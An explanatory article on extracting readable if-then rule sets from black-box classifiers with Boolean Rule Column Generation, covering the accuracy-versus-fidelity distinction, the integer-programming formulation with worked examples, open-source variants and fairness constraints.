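# Extracting Rules from Black-Box Classifiers with Boolean Rule Column Generation (BRCG): Accuracy, Generalisation and Faithfulness

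## What does it mean to extract rules from a classifier?

Rule extraction means building a short, readable set of if-then rules that reproduces the decisions of a trained machine-learning model. A bank that scores loan applications with a neural network might want half a page of rules that give nearly the same approvals and refusals, so that its staff can see what kind of applicant is refused. Boolean rule column generation (BRCG) is one method for finding such rules. Three IBM researchers, Dash, Günlük and Wei, introduced it in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) to trade a rule set's accuracy against its length. They fitted their rules to ordinary data, but the same method can also fit rules to another model's predictions.

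A binary classifier is a function that takes a list of features describing one case (an applicant's income, debts, number of accounts) and outputs one of two answers, such as yes or no, or high or low risk for a loan. A learning algorithm builds this function from training data, a collection of past cases with their true labels, such as who repaid and who defaulted. An algorithm that only stored those cases could repeat every label and still be useless for a new applicant, so researchers score the classifier on separate cases, called test data. They often use ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into ten parts, test a classifier on each part after training it on the other nine, and average the scores. A model that follows its training data too closely is overfitted. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) says that overfitting harms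 a model's predictions when the data is noisy or the sample is small.

Some classifiers are easy to read, such as a small decision tree, which is a chain of questions that anyone can follow. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and feeds the sum through a fixed curve. Craven gives several reasons why people cannot read such a network: it has hundreds or thousands of weights; the effect of one feature may depend on the values of others; and a concept that means something to a human often corresponds to a pattern across many of the hidden units (those between input and output) rather than to any single one. Networks have since grown larger. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, trained one for drug discovery that took ten familiar chemical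 properties as input and had 91,456 adjustable parameters.

A random forest is hard to read for a different reason. It combines the outputs of many decision trees, so no one tree accounts for a prediction. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to this ensemble structure. Dash and colleagues used forests of 100 trees as an "uninterpretable" benchmark for accuracy.

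Such models are usually called "black boxes". The term applies when nobody can make sense of a model's workings, or when an analyst uses only its inputs and outputs. BRCG needs only inputs and outputs, so it can treat even a forest whose trees can all be inspected as a black box.

### Rules and the yes/no features they need

Dash and colleagues illustrate their rules with a lending example, in which an applicant is high risk if they have fewer than 5 accounts, or if they have at least 7 accounts and more than $1,000 of debt. Each test, such as "debt over $1,000", is a condition. Conditions joined by AND form a clause, so the example has two clauses, one with a single condition and one with two. Clauses joined by OR form a rule set in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which outputs "high risk" if at least one clause holds. An applicant with four accounts is therefore high risk whatever their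 debt, while one with six accounts and $5,000 of debt is low risk because neither clause holds.

The complexity of a rule set is its number of clauses plus its total number of conditions, which here is 2 + 3 = 5. The clauses have no order, unlike the entries of a decision list, where the reader has to remember that all the earlier entries have failed. Rule sets vary a good deal in complexity, and so in how easy they are to read. When Dash and colleagues fitted BRCG rules to the true labels of 15 benchmark data sets and tuned them for accuracy, average complexity ranged from 4.5 to about 124.

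Every condition is a yes/no test, so the data must first be converted into yes/no features, a step called binarisation. For a numerical feature, Dash and colleagues took the sample's deciles, the nine values that cut the sorted data into ten equal parts, and made two features from each, one for values at or below the decile and one for values above it. One column of debts becomes up to 18 yes/no columns (fewer if values repeat, as they would for a count of accounts). A categorical feature gets two columns per category, an indicator and its negation, so housing with the values "own", "rent" and "other" becomes six columns. A table with five numerical features and that one categorical feature can have up to 96 columns after binarisation.

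A drawback of this step is that rules can split a feature only at the available thresholds. If two neighbouring deciles of debt lie at $800 and $1,300, no rule can contain the condition "debt over $1,000", however sharply the original model's predictions change at that point.

### Three activities that look alike

The most obvious way to learn rules from a table of past applicants is to fit them to the column of true labels. The rules then describe who defaults, and no other model is involved. Most published BRCG results are of this kind.

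Now suppose the bank already has a neural network. The analyst replaces each applicant's true label with the network's prediction and fits rules to those predictions. The procedure is otherwise unchanged, but the rules now describe the network. Such a readable imitation is called a surrogate. This one is global because it covers all the cases the original model might be given. If X stands for the cases, Y for the true labels and b for the original model, ordinary rule learning fits a rule set to the pairs (X, Y), and surrogate fitting fits one to the pairs (X, b(X)). Guidotti and colleagues (2018) call the first task "transparent box design" and the second "black box model explanation" in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*.

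An applicant who has just been refused wants to know the reason for that decision. A local explanation gives that reason and need not hold for anyone else. The method in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) fits a readable model to the original model's behaviour around a single case, then derives from it one rule for the decision and a set of minimal changes that would have reversed it. The widely used tools LIME and SHAP are also local; they estimate how much each feature contributed to one prediction. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) match explanations to people's needs. The refused applicant needs a local explanation, while a bank executive who wants to know whether the model's decisions are reasonable overall is better served by a global surrogate.

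Confusing rules about the data with rules about a model can lead to wrong conclusions, even when both sets come from the same table. *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on a tool for querying explanations, compares two decision trees of the same depth that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The first was learned from the data. The second was a surrogate for a boosted ensemble (a large collection of small trees built one after another) and matched the ensemble's output on 92.1% of held-out cases. Both trees used capital gains, but the first also used age, while the second used education. Someone who used the first tree to explain the ensemble would therefore have named age instead of education.

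Rules can also be fitted to a model's predictions to produce a classifier for use in its own right, rather than to explain the model. Johansson and colleagues describe extraction as a way to get a readable classifier that performs better than one trained on the raw labels, on the assumption that a well-trained model has smoothed out irregularities in the data. According to *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), rules meant for explanation need fidelity to the model, whereas rules meant for prediction need accuracy on unseen cases.

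### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's output matches the true label. Fidelity is the share in which the surrogate's output matches the original model's output. The table below shows the lending rule applied to eight invented applicants, assuming the rule is a surrogate for a neural network.

| Applicant | Accounts | Debt | True label | Original model | Extracted rules | Rules correct? | Rules agree with model? |
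|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | $400 | high | high | high | yes | yes |
| B | 4 | $2,500 | low | high | high | no | yes |
| C | 8 | $1,500 | high | high | high | yes | yes |
| D | 6 | $900 | low | low | low | yes | yes |
| E | 5 | $700 | low | low | low | yes | yes |
| F | 5 | $5,000 | high | high | low | no | no |
| G | 7 | $600 | high | low | low | no | yes |
| H | 4 | $100 | high | low | high | yes | no |

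The rules are correct for five of the eight applicants, an accuracy of 62.5%, and agree with the model for six, a fidelity of 75%. Applicants B and G raise fidelity but lower accuracy because the rules reproduce the model's mistakes, as a faithful imitation should. For applicant H, the rules are right and the model is wrong, which lowers their fidelity. The model is also correct for five of the eight applicants, which shows that two classifiers can be equally accurate without always agreeing.

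Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other. With only two possible answers, the rules and the model disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Their accuracies can therefore differ by at most 1 minus the fidelity, and the fidelity must be at least the sum of the two accuracies minus 1. If a model and a rule set are each right 90% of the time, they agree on at least 80% of cases even if neither was fitted to the other, so a fidelity of 85% would be unimpressive. This is why it is useful that *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) compares rules fitted to a model's decisions with rules fitted to the original labels, to find out whether the surrogate was needed at all.

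High fidelity does not guarantee good prediction. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict numbers instead of classes and found surrogates that matched their network closely but predicted worse than simple linear models trained directly on the data. Even when their outputs match, the rules and the model may rely on different features.

### Working from outside the model or from inside

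Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified extraction methods by how much of a network's interior they use. Pedagogical extraction uses none of it and fits rules to inputs and outputs alone. Decompositional extraction derives rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines them. (Methods that inspect the units but produce rules directly from input to output go by the name "eclectic".)

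One of Craven's examples is small enough to do both ways by hand. A network has five yes/no features, x1 to x5, and one output unit, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a constant of −9. The output is yes when 6x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 4x5 − 9 is greater than zero, where a feature counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if not. Someone who reads the weights can reason as follows. Without x1 the total is at most 8 − 9, so x1 must hold. The remaining terms must then add up to more than 3, which happens if x2 and x3 both hold, or if either of them holds and x5 does not. That gives three clauses:

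- x1 AND x2 AND x3
- x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5
- x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5

An analyst working pedagogically would feed the classifier all 32 combinations of the five yes/no features, without looking at the weights. The analyst would find that 8 combinations give a yes, then search for clauses that pick out those 8, which the same three clauses would do.

If the network has hidden layers, the decompositional approach also has to substitute the hidden units' rules into the output unit's rule. In another of Craven's networks, the rules for the three hidden units are "x1 AND x2", "x2 AND x3 AND x4" and "x5", and the output is yes when any of these units is on. The substitution gives a DNF in the original features.

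Both approaches are harder at realistic sizes. Thirty yes/no features have more than a billion combinations, so a pedagogical method has to work from a sample, usually the training cases, with no guarantee that its rules match the model on the rest. Decompositional methods often achieve perfect fidelity by design, as Johansson and colleagues note, but the rules may be very complex and each method works for only one type of model. Authors also use the terms differently. Mairhöfer and colleagues reserve "rule extraction" for methods that build rules from a forest's own decision structures, and call training on a model's predictions "oracle coaching". They would therefore use "oracle coaching" for fitting BRCG to a model's predictions, which the older terminology calls pedagogical extraction.

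### From TREPAN to optimised rule sets

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first rule-extraction method to 1988. They found many papers from the 1990s, then a decline, perhaps because interest in neural networks had waned, and a recent revival. Early methods often searched through possible clauses and checked each against the network. A clause can include a feature, include its negation or leave it out, so n yes/no features give 3 to the power n possible clauses, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features.

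TREPAN, the best-known pedagogical method of the 1990s, avoided this search. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* treated extraction as an ordinary learning problem. TREPAN relabels the training cases with the network's predictions and grows a decision tree on them. Ordinary tree learners have fewer cases to work with as a tree gets deeper. TREPAN therefore generates artificial cases, with feature values drawn to resemble the training data, and labels them with the network, so that it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing each question in the tree. It always extends the tree at the point that accounts for the largest share of the disagreements between tree and network.

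The results below are percentages on test data. The networks and the trees from C4.5, a standard tree learner, were trained on the true labels, while the TREPAN trees were trained on the networks' predictions.

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
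| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

On all four problems the extracted trees predicted better than trees learned from the labels, though for promoters the difference was not statistically significant. The artificial cases may account for part of this advantage, so a method that doesn't use them may not have the same advantage. For promoters, the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. The two disagreed on 14.3% of cases, but their accuracies were only 3 points apart, so between 5% and 6% of cases must have been like applicant H's, with the tree right and the network wrong.

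In the 2000s, researchers returned to training one model on another's outputs, this time to make models smaller and faster. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles this way, and Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, showed that imitating another model can work better than training on the original labels. On a speech-recognition task, a network with a single layer of about 8,000 hidden units had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on the original labels. A network of similar size had an error rate of 21.6% when trained to imitate an ensemble of nine deep networks. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the idea further and called it "distillation". In this work the imitating model was itself a neural network, which took less computation to run but was no easier to read.

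Older rule learners relied on shortcuts, such as finding one rule at a time and removing the cases it covered. In the 2010s, several groups began to optimise accuracy and simplicity together, usually by compiling a long list of candidate rules and then selecting from it. BRCG does without this list and generates clauses only as they are needed. Optimising a whole model at once brings a moderate benefit, at least for decision trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites several studies that found gains of a few percentage points on unseen data over building them step by step.

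Researchers designed these rule learners to train on true labels. Arya and colleagues, who included BRCG in an open-source IBM toolkit, connected them to earlier work on rule extraction. For a bank executive with a complex model already in use, they suggested training BRCG on that model's predictions, citing model compression and distillation as precedent.

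## How does BRCG find a short rule set?

BRCG looks for the rule set with the lowest loss, a count of errors on the training data, among all rule sets up to a given complexity. Checking every rule set is infeasible, since the 96-column loan table allows about 8 × 10²⁸ clauses (many of them self-contradictory). BRCG therefore keeps a short list of clauses and alternates between finding the best way to use them and searching for a missing clause that would lower the loss further. The method is called "column generation" because the solver receives the optimisation problem as a table of numbers in which each clause is a column.

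### The integer program

Dash and colleagues write the problem as an integer program, in which a solver minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities and some quantities must be whole numbers. Cases with a "yes" in the label column are positives and the rest are negatives. A clause covers a case if the case meets all its conditions. The program uses these symbols:

- wₖ is 1 if the rule set contains clause k, and 0 otherwise
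- ξᵢ is 1 if the rule set misses positive i, and 0 otherwise
- nₖ is the number of negatives that clause k covers
- cₖ is the complexity of clause k, which is one plus its number of conditions
- C is the highest total complexity that the user will accept

The solver minimises the sum of all ξᵢ plus the sum of all nₖwₖ, subject to three constraints:

- Coverage: for each positive i, ξᵢ plus the number of chosen clauses that cover i must be at least 1.
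- Complexity: the sum of all cₖwₖ must be at most C.
- Range: each wₖ is 0 or 1, and no ξᵢ is below 0.

The coverage constraint requires a chosen clause to cover each positive, or else the positive counts as an error. The preprint left out the lower limit on ξᵢ. A referee for Dash and colleagues pointed out that, without this limit, ξᵢ could be −1 for a positive covered by two clauses, which would wrongly reduce the loss.

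This way of counting errors, called the Hamming loss, measures how many clauses someone would have to add or remove to correct each mistake. A missed positive counts once, because one new clause can cover it. A negative that satisfies several clauses counts once for each of them, because the answer stays "yes" until all of them are removed. Suppose the clauses for high risk are "fewer than 5 accounts" and "debt over $1,000". An applicant with 4 accounts and $2,500 of debt who repaid the loan satisfies both, and so adds 2 to the loss, although the rule set made only one mistake.

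BRCG uses this double counting because it simplifies the computation. With the Hamming loss, each clause adds a fixed amount nₖ to the total, whatever other clauses the rule set contains. The 0-1 loss, which counts each error once, needs an extra variable for each negative and a constraint for each pair of a negative and a clause that covers it. The number of such pairs can grow exponentially with the number of features.

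The two losses can lead to very different rule sets. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2023), which extends the 2018 work, proves that minimising the Hamming loss can produce arbitrarily more errors than minimising the 0-1 loss. The proof constructs a dataset that, with 20 features, has 43,758 positives and 2 negatives. Each available clause covers one positive and both negatives. Choosing every clause gives 2 errors. But each clause lowers the Hamming loss by 1 for the positive it covers and raises it by 2 for the negatives, so minimising that loss gives an empty rule set, which misses all 43,758 positives.

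The difference almost disappeared on real data. Lawless and colleagues took a fixed pool of clauses from random forests, chose rule sets from it under each loss, and repeated this for 100 random splits of each data set. They fitted the rules to true labels and scored them against true labels, with these results for four of the data sets:

| Data set | Solving time, Hamming (s) | Solving time, 0-1 (s) | Test accuracy, Hamming (%) | Test accuracy, 0-1 (%) |
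|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 1.9 | 278.5 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| FICO (credit) | 6.2 | 214.2 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 7.0 | 270.4 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| Gas (chemical sensors) | 24.4 | 190.7 | 96.9 | 97.0 |

### Relaxation, dual values and reduced cost

Requiring whole-number clause weights makes the problem slow to solve, so BRCG drops this requirement during the search. In the resulting linear relaxation, a clause can have any non-negative weight, such as 0.25. Solvers can find the best solution to the relaxation much faster, but a solution with fractional weights is not a usable rule set. The loss of the best relaxed solution is never higher than that of the best rule set, because the relaxation also allows every rule set.

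Along with the weights, the solver returns a dual value for each constraint, which is the rate at which the loss would fall if the constraint were slightly looser. The dual value of a positive, μᵢ, is high if the current clauses miss that positive or cover it only at a cost. The dual value of the complexity limit, λ, is the loss that one more unit of complexity would save. From these numbers BRCG calculates the reduced cost of any clause that is not yet on the list:

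reduced cost = nₖ − (the sum of μᵢ over the positives that the clause covers) + λcₖ

The clause's reduced cost increases with the number of negatives it covers and decreases with the dual values of the positives it covers. It also increases with the clause's complexity, which leaves less complexity for other clauses. In the published version, Dash and colleagues describe the reduced cost as the largest possible change in the loss per unit of weight on the new clause. If it is negative, adding the clause may lower the loss.

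### A worked example

Suppose there are three features, a, b and c, and that 110 stands for a case with a and b but not c. The positives are 110, 111 and 011, and the negatives are 100, 010 and 001. There are seven possible clauses. (BRCG would also use the negated features, but they change neither result below.)

| Clause | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Complexity | Reduced cost, empty list | Reduced cost, C = 6, after adding "a AND b" | Reduced cost, C = 3, at the end |
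|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 110, 111 | 100 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| b | 110, 111, 011 | 010 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 111, 011 | 001 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| a AND b | 110, 111 | none | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| a AND c | 111 | none | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| b AND c | 111, 011 | none | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| a AND b AND c | 111 | none | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With C = 6, an empty list misses all three positives, so the loss is 3. Covering any one of them would reduce the loss by 1, so each has a dual value of 1, while λ is 0 because none of the allowed complexity is used. Three clauses tie for the lowest reduced cost, −2. We assume the search returns "a AND b".

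With "a AND b" at weight 1, only 011 is still an error and the loss is 1. The dual value of 011 is 1, and those of 110 and 111 are now 0 because covering them again would not reduce the loss. The value of λ is still 0, since 3 of the 6 units of complexity are unused. Only "b AND c" now has a negative reduced cost, so BRCG adds it. The two clauses cover every positive and no negative, using all 6 units of complexity, so the loss is at its minimum of zero. Both weights are whole numbers, so the relaxed solution is already a usable rule set: "a AND b, OR b AND c".

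With C = 3 there is room for only one of these clauses. The relaxation allows fractional weights, and its solution puts 0.75 on "b" and 0.25 on each of "a AND b" and "b AND c". The total complexity is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 3, and the weights on the clauses that cover each positive add up to at least 1. The only loss is 0.75, from the one negative that "b" covers. The dual values are 0.75 for 110 and 011, 0 for 111, and 0.25 for λ. No clause has a negative reduced cost (last column of the table), so no other clause can improve the relaxed solution. The value of λ means that each extra unit of complexity lowers the relaxed loss by 0.25, which agrees with the fall from 0.75 at C = 3 to zero at C = 6.

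The loss of an actual rule set is a whole number, so if no relaxed solution has a loss below 0.75, no rule set can have a loss below 1. The clause "b" covers all three positives and one negative, so its loss is 1 and it is optimal for C = 3. The clause "a AND b" is equally good, since it covers no negatives and misses one positive. BRCG can therefore prove that a rule set is optimal even when the relaxed solution contains fractions.

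### The pricing problem

With seven clauses, anyone can calculate every reduced cost by hand. On a real table, finding the clause with the lowest reduced cost is an integer program of its own, called the pricing problem. Let zⱼ be 1 if the new clause contains feature j, and let δᵢ be 1 if the clause covers case i. The solver minimises the reduced cost in terms of these variables, subject to three constraints:

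- For each positive i and each feature j that it lacks, δᵢ + zⱼ is at most 1.
- For each negative i, δᵢ plus the sum of zⱼ over the features it lacks is at least 1.
- The clause contains at most D features, where D is a limit set by the user.

These constraints make the clause behave as an AND. The positive 110 lacks c, so it cannot count as covered if the clause contains c. The negative 010 lacks a and c, so it must count as covered if the clause contains neither. Covering positives and avoiding negatives both lower the reduced cost, so the constraints only have to stop uncovered positives from counting as covered and covered negatives from counting as uncovered.

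Lawless and colleagues proved that the pricing problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. They did this by rewriting another hard problem, minimum vertex cover, as a pricing problem. The goal in vertex cover is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point becomes a feature, and each link becomes a negative example that lacks only the two features at its ends. A clause avoids that example only if it contains at least one of those two features, so the shortest clause that avoids all the negative examples gives the smallest vertex cover.

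Lawless and colleagues also found that a simple implementation can get stuck. Solvers often limit each weight to at most 1, and this limit has its own dual value, which the reduced cost formula leaves out. A clause already on the list can then still appear to have a negative reduced cost, so the pricing problem returns it repeatedly instead of finding useful new ones. They removed the upper limit. In principle this lets a clause count more than once, but they never saw a weight above 1 in an optimal solution.

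### When the search can stop

If the lowest reduced cost is zero or more, no clause outside the list can lower the relaxed loss, so BRCG has found the minimum over all possible clauses without listing them all. If the weights are whole numbers, the rule set is optimal. If some are fractions, BRCG solves the integer program using only the clauses on the list and compares the resulting loss with the relaxed loss rounded up. If the two are equal, as they are for C = 3 above, the rule set is optimal.

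If the rule set found does not match the lower bound, either the bound is too low or the best rule set needs a clause that the search never generated. Finding out which requires branch-and-price, a method that splits the problem into smaller ones and generates more columns for each. Dash and colleagues did not use it because they considered it too slow.

A bound is available even if the search stops early. Each clause has a complexity of at least 2, so at most C/2 clauses fit into a rule set, and each of these can lower the loss by no more than the size of the most negative reduced cost. The loss of the best rule set is therefore at least:

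(current relaxed loss) + (C/2) × (lowest reduced cost), rounded up

Lawless and colleagues later adjusted the formula so that a positive reduced cost counts as zero. The bound is weak until the search is nearly finished. In the example with C = 6, stopping when the list contains only "a AND b" gives a bound of 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2, which is uninformative because a loss cannot be negative.

Proofs of this kind are most valuable when a rule set makes many errors on its training data, because they show that the search did not cause those errors. Dash and colleagues obtained optimal or nearly optimal rule sets for three small data sets, on heart disease, liver disorders and blood donation, where training accuracy was below 90%. For blood donation with C = 15, they proved that the loss was within 0.7% of the best possible. Such a proof applies only to the training data, the Hamming loss, the chosen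 complexity limit and the available thresholds.

The tic-tac-toe task is to recognise boards with three marks in a row, which a rule set can do exactly. There are eight possible lines, so eight clauses with three conditions each are enough, for a complexity of 8 + 24 = 32. BRCG found rules of exactly that complexity and classified every test board correctly, while a random forest reached 98.8% accuracy.

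### What large data sets cost

To prove that the search is complete, the solver must solve the last pricing problem exactly. Dash and colleagues could do this only for small data sets (roughly, fewer than two thousand cases and a few hundred yes/no features). For larger ones, they used three shortcuts.

In the main comparison, each pricing problem had a time limit of 45 seconds and the whole search had a limit of 300 seconds. Stopping a pricing problem early does little harm as long as the solver has found a clause with a negative reduced cost, because any such clause may improve the solution. BRCG adds every such clause the solver has found, not only the best.

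When the solver runs out of time without finding a clause with negative reduced cost or proving that none exists, BRCG switches to a fast heuristic that often finds good clauses but may miss some. The heuristic builds clauses one condition at a time, up to five conditions. The 2023 version uses a beam search, which keeps the 50 best clauses with one condition, extends them and keeps the 20 best with two, then keeps 6, 6 and 5 at the next three lengths. BRCG can also rule out some clauses without missing a good one. Adding a condition can only reduce the number of cases a clause covers, so if a clause's complexity cost already exceeds the combined dual values of its positives, no longer version can have a negative reduced cost, and BRCG can discard them all.

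On the largest data sets, even the relaxed pricing problem is difficult to solve, so Dash and colleagues built it from a random sample of about two thousand cases. If it was still too big, they also sampled the features. A clause that looks useful on the sample may be less useful on the full data, and the search cannot find a good clause if the sample leaves out one of its features.

With these shortcuts BRCG still produces a rule set, but nobody knows how far it is from the best one. More computing time might help. One referee thought the 300-second limit was low, since a bank that wanted readable rules for detecting fraud would wait a few days for them. The published version explains that the authors chose this limit because they had to run the method many times and wanted to show that integer programming works even with limited computing. Another referee doubted that the approach could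 handle very large problems, because they would be too large for the solvers used for the linear relaxation.

### Comparison with other rule learners

Dash and colleagues compared BRCG with three other methods that trade accuracy against complexity. Bayesian Rule Sets collects frequent combinations of conditions, then selects among them with a randomised search. The other two, alternating minimisation and block coordinate descent, fix the number of clauses in advance and improve them piece by piece. The researchers trained all the methods on true labels and scored them against true labels on test data.

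Dash and colleagues varied each method's complexity setting and plotted accuracy against complexity. BRCG's curve was consistently the highest on 7 of the 15 data sets, while no rival led on more than two. In the published version, which added the FICO credit data, BRCG led on 8 of 16. It did not lead on the two data sets with the most features. On some others, alternating minimisation or block coordinate descent was more accurate at the lowest complexities, which matters to anyone who wants the shortest possible rules.

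The researchers then tuned each method for accuracy and added RIPPER, an older rule learner designed for accuracy alone. BRCG's accuracy was never more than 1 percentage point below RIPPER's, and on several large data sets its rules were much shorter. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with complexity in brackets.

| Data set | BRCG | RIPPER | Alternating minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 90.0 (9.9) | 89.9 (56.4) | 90.0 (6.8) |
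| FICO (credit) | 71.7 (13.3) | 71.8 (88.1) | 71.2 (8.7) |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 85.3 (93.0) | 84.5 (177.3) | 80.7 (11.5) |
| Adult (income) | 83.5 (88.0) | 83.6 (133.3) | 83.0 (15.0) |
| Liver patients | 69.6 (10.9) | 69.8 (9.5) | 71.5 (0.0) |

BRCG's advantage over alternating minimisation depends on the data. On the telescope signals, its longer rules gained almost 5 points of accuracy, but on the income data, rules about six times as long gained only half a point. On the liver patient data, alternating minimisation produced an empty rule set, which gives everyone the same answer, yet the empty set was more accurate than BRCG's rules. A low complexity limit can therefore be a better choice than the setting that looks most accurate in tuning.

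The FICO data also provides an example of what BRCG produces. The most accurate rule set with two simple clauses predicts that an applicant will repay if either of these holds:

- at least 23 satisfactory accounts AND a risk estimate of at least 70 AND a revolving balance of at most 63% of the credit limit
- at most 22 satisfactory accounts AND a risk estimate of at least 76 AND a revolving balance of at most 78% of the credit limit

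A higher risk estimate is better, so applicants with fewer accounts need a higher estimate but can owe somewhat more. The rule set has a complexity of only 8 and, according to Lawless and colleagues, won FICO's 2018 challenge for interpretable machine learning.

### BRCG-light

Most people who try BRCG today are likely to use a different version from the one in the 2018 experiments, which used CPLEX, a commercial solver that many users cannot afford or get access to. Arya and colleagues therefore wrote a "light" version, which needs no integer-programming solver, for IBM's AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) toolkit.

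BRCG-light replaces the complexity limit C with penalties added to the loss, λ₀ for each clause and λ₁ for each condition in it. It also divides the Hamming loss by the number of training cases. The user chooses λ₀ and λ₁, unlike the dual value λ. BRCG-light still solves the linear relaxation and calculates dual values, but it uses beam search instead of the solver for both the pricing problem and the final choice of clauses.

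The AIX360 documentation page *Directly Interpretable Supervised Explainers* gives 0.001 as the default for both charges. A clause with three conditions then adds 0.004 to the total. With 10,000 training cases, that equals 40 errors, so the clause is worth including only if it lowers the Hamming loss by more than 40. In the six-case example, one error adds 1/6, so under the default charges "a AND b, OR b AND c" has a lower total (0.006) than "b" (about 0.169). A user who wants rules of a particular length has to try different charges. Dash and colleagues had preferred an explicit limit because it gives better control over length.

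Beam search also leaves BRCG-light unable to prove that its rules are optimal. At each length, the search keeps only the best few clauses, five by default, to extend. It will miss a good three-condition clause if it kept none of the two-condition clauses contained in that clause. A clause with a negative reduced cost may therefore exist even when the search finds none.

Arya and colleagues tested BRCG-light on the same 15 data sets, again with true labels. On average, its trade-off between accuracy and complexity was worse than the integer-programming version's but better than the three competing methods'. Keeping five clauses at each length gave better results than keeping one or three on most data sets, especially the larger ones. Published results for "BRCG" can come from either version, so anyone comparing them needs to know which one was used.

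Another open-source version, the Python package col_gen_estimator, is closer to the original. It keeps the limit C and solves the pricing problem with the free integer-programming solver CBC. By default it sets no limit on the number of rounds. It also lets the user give missed positives more weight than false alarms, an option that Dash and colleagues mentioned but did not pursue.

### Data with thousands of features

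Binarisation can turn 56 numerical features into more than 1,000 columns. Genetic data can have far more columns, since each variant is a yes/no feature. *Iterative Rule Extension for Logic Analysis of Data* (Balvert, 2021) presents IRELAND, a method designed for tables with up to 10,000 cases and 10,000 features.

Like BRCG, IRELAND builds a pool of clauses and chooses a rule set from it, but it shrinks the search for new clauses differently, by keeping all the features and negatives and sampling only from the positives that the current rules miss. Each search looks for the clause that covers the most sampled positives without exceeding a limit on false alarms. IRELAND runs these searches under several limits, so its pool includes clauses that raise few false alarms and clauses that catch more positives but raise more false alarms. An analyst can then quickly draw a curve showing how many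 more positives the rules catch as the number of false alarms rises.

Balvert compared BRCG and IRELAND on random yes/no tables, labelling the cases with random DNF rules so that a perfect rule set always existed. She then made a second collection in which she flipped 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the labels. On the clean data, IRELAND nearly always had a lower loss and a shorter running time. On the noisy data, the results depended mostly on the number of features. Up to about 1,000 features, BRCG found similarly good rules and was often much faster. With more features, BRCG often ran out of memory or found no solution within four hours, while IRELAND still found one.

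The threshold of 1,000 features is a useful rule of thumb, but it comes from labels that followed a DNF apart from noise. Real labels rarely do, and a trained model's predictions may not either. IRELAND also limits the number of clauses and the length of each clause instead of their total complexity, so its rules may be longer than BRCG's for the same accuracy.

More recent work has returned to exact solutions. *Exact and Efficient Methods for Identifying Carcinogenic Multi-Hit Gene Combinations* (2026) searches for sets of genes that together indicate cancer, and treats each set as a clause with at most nine genes. Its exact pricing method is fast enough to make branch-and-price practical, which guarantees an optimal solution. The result does not carry over directly to BRCG, which has a different pricing problem, but it suggests that a firm limit on clause length can make exact search feasible.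 *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) applies integer programming to networks of Boolean rules.

### Adding fairness constraints

Because BRCG's goal is written as a list of constraints, users can add their own. Lawless and colleagues used this to limit differences between groups of people, such as men and women. Under "equality of opportunity", the rules must miss about the same share of positives in each group. This share is the average of ξᵢ over the group's positives, so the new constraint keeps the two averages within a chosen amount, ε, of each other.

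In the original program, ξᵢ drops to 0 as soon as a chosen clause covers positive i, because that lowers the loss. With a fairness constraint, a solution could even out the averages by counting correctly classified positives in one group as errors. Lawless and colleagues therefore added a constraint that forces ξᵢ to 0 whenever a chosen clause covers positive i.

A stricter standard, "equalised odds", also requires similar rates of false alarms across groups. The Hamming loss is again a poor measure here, because it counts clauses instead of people. If every negative in one group satisfies one clause and a single negative in the other satisfies many, the two totals can match even though the rules wrongly flag every negative in the first group and only one in the second. Lawless and colleagues proved that the gap in false alarms can therefore be arbitrarily large. In their experiments, however,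 the rules stayed within the intended limit on the training data and came close to it on test data.

The researchers tested the method on three data sets with true labels. One of them, COMPAS, concerns whether defendants reoffend. Without a fairness constraint, a sample rule set was right on 67.2% of test cases, and the groups differed by 20 percentage points in missed positives and 22 in false alarms. With ε set to 0.05, accuracy fell to 65.1% and the gaps shrank to 1 and 3.4 points. The rules also stayed short. Average complexity on COMPAS rose only from 9.2 to 11.2 as the researchers tightened ε for equality of opportunity from 0.5 to 0.01.

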